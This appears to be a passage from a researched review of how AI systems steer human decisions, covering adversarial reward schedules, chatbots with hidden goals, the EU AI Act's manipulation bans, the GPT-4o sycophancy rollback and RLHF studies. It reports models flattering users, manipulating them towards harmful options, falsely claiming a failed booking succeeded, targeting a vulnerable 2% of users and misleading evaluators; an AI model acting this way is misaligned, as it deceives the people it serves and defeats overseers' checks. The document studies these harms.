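The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and sent any part of them to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner returned some share of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from people whose partner repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a higher repayment. The adversary then took the partner's role and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

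The selfish adversary's goal was to earn as much as possible. It made high repayments at first so that people would send more later, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent only 4 units in an early round, it might return 75% of the resulting 12, which left that person with 25 units instead of 20.

For the fair adversary, Dezfouli and colleagues changed only the goal, rewarding it for a smaller gap between the two players' total earnings. When a person sent 10 units, it returned roughly a third of the 30 it received, so both players ended the round with about 20. It also started with generous repayments, because no repayment can make earnings equal when someone sends very little. People's investments grew over the rounds, and the final gap was smaller than with either random repayments or the selfish adversary.

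The same predictor therefore supported both a partner that exploited people's trust and one that rewarded it. But the fair version still steered people who had not asked to be steered. It also aimed for equality rather than what was best for the person, so it would have counted an outcome that left the person well ahead as a failure.

### How far the results reach

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Each smiley face was worth one cent, so all 50 rewards in the first task came to 50 cents. The adversary also controlled everything people could learn about their options, whereas a shopper can compare prices elsewhere, ask a friend or leave. We can't infer from these results how far such a system could shift a decision that matters to someone.

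In a harder task, the learner model's predictions may also be less reliable. The model is trained on ordinary play, but the adversary creates situations that ordinary play doesn't contain. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. A broad predictor such as Centaur could in principle replace them, but an adversary would have to train on Centaur's simulated sessions, which are its weak point.

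The experiments show that an operator can steer people without a theory of human weakness. The operator needs records of past choices, control over some of the rewards, and a target. Many app companies have all three, since they log what users do and decide who sees a discount and when. The second task shows that a schedule can work even without tracking the individual user.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

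A chatbot can influence people through what it tells them, which gives it many more options than a reward schedule. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. Each participant played a user with a prewritten request about either a purchase or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Participants rated four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

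One option suited the request best, and the other three were harmful. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options might be one that cost more than the user's budget, one whose subscription fees exceeded the budget over time, and one that was available only for pre-order and had few or no reviews. The neutral assistant was told to help the user. The second assistant had a hidden goal, which awarded 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the participant's personality scores.

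| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, which would make the difference a little smaller.)

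The list of tactics made almost no difference, presumably because GPT-4o could already sell a bad product without it. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. In the scenarios about emotional problems, fewer than 10% did.

Nobody in this experiment spent any money, and the ratings may not match what people would really do. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so part of the difference may come from good advice by the neutral assistant rather than manipulation by the others.

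In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

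*The Illusion of Choice* (2026) studied AI systems that look up documents before giving advice. The researchers planted misleading sources and told the system to reframe what it found. The accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points. Even after the researchers revealed that manipulation was possible, only 60% of the people who had been manipulated recognised it, while 30% of the others wrongly suspected that they had been.

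### Influence through facts and influence through bias

Someone may follow a chatbot's bad advice because they fell for a psychological trick, believed a false statement, or heard good arguments for only one side. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, come closest to testing which of these matters. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements.

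A third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one answer. In one condition, the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions still changed people's views about equally, and more than the cards did. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view that people already held, but not at reversing one or at getting them to invest a bonus. It reversed more opinions than the other version only in the health task. In that task, the version told not to deceive strengthened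 existing views less than the cards did.

Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting. But the experiment provides little evidence that psychological tricks account for most of a chatbot's influence.

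In other large experiments, AI persuaded people with facts. As Akbulut and colleagues report, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI's political arguments persuaded people mainly through the amount of factual information they contained, and that personalisation made only a small difference. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If the facts are true and fairly selected, this is ordinary persuasion, and a person who changes their mind in response is reasoning well.

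A one-sided selection of true facts is harder to classify. A complete and accurate comparison could not favour the worse of Greubel and colleagues' two funds, so the chatbot must have steered people through omission, false statements or their trust in it. None of these requires people to have a cognitive bias, because it is sensible to rely on an adviser who usually knows more. Teaching people to recognise psychological tricks may therefore protect them less than giving them a way to check what the chatbot tells them.

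### Detecting a schedule built to steer

A reward schedule contains no statements to check, and each reward may look harmless by itself. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes looking for the schedule's effect in the user's behaviour. It studies the same kinds of task as Dezfouli and colleagues' first two, but models people with a network of only four hidden units, which is small enough to examine directly.

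The method looks for fixed points in this network. If someone keeps choosing one option and getting no reward, their preference shifts until it settles at a fixed point. In the two-option task, this point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. These values are log-odds, equivalent to probabilities of about 44% and 75%, so with the adversary, a string of missing rewards no longer left people close to indifferent.

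George and colleagues suggest that an auditor could fit such a network to each user's history, calculate the fixed point, and flag users whose fixed point has drifted outside the normal range. They also found that a person's fixed points before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (r = −0.60, or about 36% of the variance). The people who resisted, 36% of the total, had been almost indifferent between the options beforehand.

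The proposal has been tested on two laboratory tasks but not on a real app. An unusual fixed point could have an innocent cause, such as an improvement in the product. An auditor would need records from comparable users who were not being steered, and those may not exist on a platform that steers everyone. If the auditor had access to the platform's code and logs, a more direct test would be to check whether rewards depend on predictions of the user's next action. The finding about susceptibility is as useful to a manipulator as to an auditor, since it identifies the people worth targeting.

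### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), whose wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
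- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not binding, as *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes through the guidelines condition by condition. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for people to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence.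 Open and accurate appeals to emotion count as lawful persuasion.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe, widespread and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The examples for the second ban include a toy that encourages children to take growing risks and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory financial products.

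Neither ban requires an intention to manipulate, so both can apply to models that learn to manipulate from users' approval. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot must take proportionate measures before release to prevent manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, a provider that has taken appropriate precautions is not liable under this ban for an incidental effect.

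### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce Article 5 against companies. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the ban on sexual deepfakes, which joined the list of prohibited practices on 2 December 2026. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). There appears to be no published fine for manipulation under either ban yet.

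Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had separate powers over general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers are relevant to manipulation because the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI (McNeil, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). However, their first test concerns incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

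### Applying the test to the two squares

Dezfouli and colleagues ran their experiment years before the AI Act existed, but it makes a good test case. The table compares it with an invented app that uses the same method to time its cashback offers so that users choose an expensive loan:

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | The experiment | The loan app |
|---|---|---|
| On the market, in service or in use | No, if the research exemption applies | Yes |
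| Prohibited technique | Arguably manipulative | Arguably manipulative |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm | No | Possibly |

The AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research. The Commission's guidelines explicitly permit research on how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tested the adversary on its own customers could not rely on the exemption.

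The technique is the most debatable condition. The smiley faces are in plain view, so they are not subliminal in the sense of the guidelines' examples. The adversary also makes no false statement, although telling people that the rewards were random would be deceptive. The best argument that the condition is met is that the technique is manipulative, because it deliberately hides half of the evidence from people who have no other way to compare the squares. A defendant could reply that drawing conclusions from one's own experience isn't a bias. The guidelines still leave room for calling the technique manipulative, since they also cover circumstances that make people easier to influence.

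Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary distorted people's choices. It was scored on how often people chose a target square, and on average they chose it 70 times in 100, compared with 50 for an even split. People also could not make an informed choice, because they never found out that both squares held the same number of rewards.

The experiment clearly doesn't meet the ban's harm condition, because the squares were equally good and only cents were at stake. With the loan app, the same shift in behaviour could leave people with debts they can't repay. Whether the ban applies therefore depends more on the outcome of the steering than on the method. The ban wouldn't cover the fair adversary, for the same reason. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists subliminal encouragement to stop smoking among the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant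 harm.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't apply to the experiment either, because the adversary responded to people's choices, not their age, disability or social and economic situation. George and colleagues could predict from patterns in people's choices who was easy to steer, but the article doesn't list that kind of vulnerability. If the loan app singled out such users, only the first ban would protect them, unless they were also mostly old, disabled or poor.

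The guidelines recommend transparency as a way to stay within lawful persuasion, but in chatbot experiments, Greubel and colleagues found that disclosing an interest did not make the chatbot less influential. A bank could be open about its motives and still move many customers into a worse fund. Counting a model's manipulative techniques before release wouldn't reliably show how much it influences people, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a model could use far fewer of them and often have the same effect.

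Steering that causes too little harm to fall under Article 5 of the AI Act may still break other EU laws. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. Under the law on unfair commercial practices, it is enough that a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's decision, though this test is poorly suited to a system that adapts to each person.

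## GPT-4o and training on user approval

Dezfouli and colleagues built a model of human choice and trained an adversary to exploit it. But a chatbot can learn to exploit a bias that nobody has modelled if the people who score its answers have that bias. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily. Agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support is called sycophancy.

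### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May 2025 it published a second account with more technical detail, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weights given to these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

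OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

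Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and they report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed.

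### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. It also did well in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, including one known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

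Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the two sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

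OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unfavorable impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason for choosing HH over other versions. If users like flattery, both steps favour a flattering model. An A/B test that measures approval can't show that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way.

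### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. People soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, including answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

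The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was the March update, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases are spread over months and several versions of the model, so they can't show how much harm the April update did or how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

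OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities.

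### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user makes a factual mistake, and a model can either agree with it or correct it. Raters can't easily check who is right, so accuracy doesn't affect their choice, and 60% of them prefer the answer that agrees. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula gives agreement a reward ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than correction.

Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. The raters' mild preference is therefore enough to take a model from agreeing with such mistakes 10% of the time to about 86%, even though nobody told it that people like to hear they are right.

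Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. For a reward r, training makes a model agree with a false belief more often exactly when e^(r/β) is higher on average for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. Because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn a higher reward on average. The change is small when the original model almost never agrees with the mistake, since training then has few such answers to reinforce.

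They also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Training on human feedback therefore doesn't always increase agreement, and in this test the reward models favoured correction more often.

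Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs buttons come from the people who wrote the prompts. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 10%. Horter and colleagues instead reduce the influence of ratings that look biased. Both methods require recognising the error during training, which is hardest for questions that raters also get wrong.

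### A toy reward with three answers

The next example uses invented numbers and adds a second reward signal, as OpenAI did. A user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the plan's profit forecast contains an arithmetic error. The main signal mostly measures accuracy, and the approval signal predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main signal | Approval signal | Total, 20% approval | Total, 60% approval |
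|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the error bluntly | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Points out the error kindly | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Praises the plan and misses the error | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

With a weight of 20% on approval, the kind correction has the highest total. The approval signal improves the model here, because the main signal alone gives both corrections the same score. Once the weight passes 50%, for example at 60%, the flattering wrong answer has the highest total.

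The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose approval starts at a weight of 20%, and two teams each propose adding 20 percentage points. Either change alone brings the weight to 40%, where the kind correction still wins 7.2 to 6.6. Both together bring it to 60%, where the kind correction loses. OpenAI has described something similar but has not published its weights.

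### Training on real users' hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and published the results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users:

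| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training made the chatbot more cheerful but also made it say goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

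Here the model exploited a human habit that its developers had not planned for. The habit is harmless, but the same process would pick up a harmful one. The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. OpenAI's testers complained that HH prolonged conversations too much, while Meta's chatbot ended them too readily. Training on approval can therefore have opposite effects on behaviour, depending on when users click.

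### Simulated users who reward harm

About half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied more dangerous habits in a controlled setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ratings with KTO and repeated the process.

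| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Replies that did not mention the error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Advice on a risky choice | Short-term enjoyment after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
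| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It came from the ratings rather than from the ideas KTO borrows from prospect theory, since Williams and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with another method.

In a further experiment on personal problems, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot learned to use details in the users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart, giving appropriate advice to the 98% and encouraging the 2% to do what they wanted. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target them when the researchers left these traits out of the descriptions.

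A safety test that averages over typical users is unlikely to detect such a model. When these users made up 2% of the training population, the model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would see an improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to another form of deception, trying to talk users out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

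The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, chose settings in which they expected trouble, and describe the setting about risky choices as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people give it. This limitation is less serious because a minority of 2% was enough to produce the problems. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

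Paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit than users. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, whereas it can adapt to individual users.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on approval can mislead people who are trying to judge accuracy. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

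RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but it barely changed how many were correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

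After training, the model that answered questions about stories invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model that wrote programs had been rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut off most of each story, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not identify right answers. Since the trained model could rarely work out the right answer either, a more persuasive argument was nearly the only way to score higher.

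Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they restored the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. Restoring the stories mattered most, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model.

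They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. Carroll was himself a lead author of the study with simulated users. I think the original experiment still shows what happens when neither the model nor its scorer can find the truth, which may well occur on very hard tasks. But the increases of 18 to 24 points don't estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

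### What agreement does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common flattery was. They compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several Llama models, with human judgements. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed users 48% more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts was zero by definition, so a relative increase would be undefined. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's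 signature onto a document.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's ratings, compared with the critical ones:

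| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologising and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

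People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called the sycophantic model objective or fair. Training on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and we can't tell how either compares with getting no advice. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts, so some of the agreement may have been deserved. The participants were all in the US, and other cultures may have different norms about apologising.

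### Newer models

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and was much less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October, OpenAI updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

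Developers can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy once they measure it. The 49% that Cheng and colleagues found also comes from older models, and current ones may behave differently. But *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. The booking experiment is some evidence for this, since removing the lies led the chatbot to use a subtler trick.

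The commercial pressure also remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

### When user feedback helps

User feedback also corrects real faults. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and paid raters may not know what ordinary users need. Users' complaints also exposed the problem with the April update, which the company's own tests had missed. But those users explained what was wrong, and a thumbs-down click comes with no explanation. Feedback works best for faults the user can see, such as an answer that ignores the question. In the booking task, users rewarded the lie because they couldn't see that the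 booking had failed.

Warmth is also different from flattery. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship, but the content of the reply had a large effect. A developer can therefore make a chatbot honest without making it cold, and a colder tone alone would not stop it from endorsing bad behaviour. However, training on user approval rewards both warmth and flattery. At Meta, the training mostly made the chatbot's tone more positive, but its helpfulness score also fell.

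Long-term measures are a more doubtful remedy. Much depends on what the company measures, and people who enjoy flattery may keep coming back for it. Tracking daily return would not have stopped the April update, since HH's users came back more often. Han and colleagues found that people whose first-day replies earned more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

Delayed ratings would help more when users eventually discover the fault. A traveller who gave a booking a thumbs-up would change the rating after finding there was no ticket. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user may never find out and might give the same high rating a month later. In such cases, a developer could ask whether the quarrel was resolved instead of whether the advice was good. That information is slow to collect and depends on much besides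 the chatbot. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

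## When people trust a model too much or too little

People who can't check a model's answers still have to decide how much to rely on them. Their trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the model is. A model that behaves like a person could make its reliability easier to judge, because people have a lifetime of practice at judging what other people know. But people could also trust such a model more than they should, as they do with sycophantic replies.

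### Guessing what else a model can do

People who see a student solve a calculus problem usually assume that the student can add. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

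Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, but after training on the survey, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could pick out the pairs that did with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that a random pair that changed minds gets a higher score than a random pair that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to BERT's predictions, wrong answers changed minds more often than right ones (46% compared with 32%).

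Inferring one ability from another fails when a model's abilities don't go together as a person's would. Participants who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user gives A only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. After seeing B solve a hard problem, the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds, and it gets a third of them wrong.

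To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of users' beliefs and scored each belief as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the user's belief that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 (higher is better):

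| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of eight models when mistakes did little harm and last when they did a lot, though the scores in the last column hardly differ. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubted the wrong answers. Values near 0.38 mean that users gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. Nobody in the study chose tasks for a model, so the study measured beliefs, not the results of acting on them. All eight models are now very old.

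A small follow-up is more directly relevant to human-like errors. Participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from people and which from models. Their confidence tracked other people's accuracy fairly well but was much less clearly related to the models' accuracy. This result is based on 585 pairs of questions from two tasks, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

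A model that struggled where people struggle might be easier to use safely, because users' ordinary guesses about where it would fail would be right. Models have differed a lot in how closely their difficulties match people's. *KMMLU* (2024), which tested models on Korean exam questions, found that their accuracy hardly varied with how difficult people found the questions. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 open models struggled with the same wordings of everyday reasoning problems.

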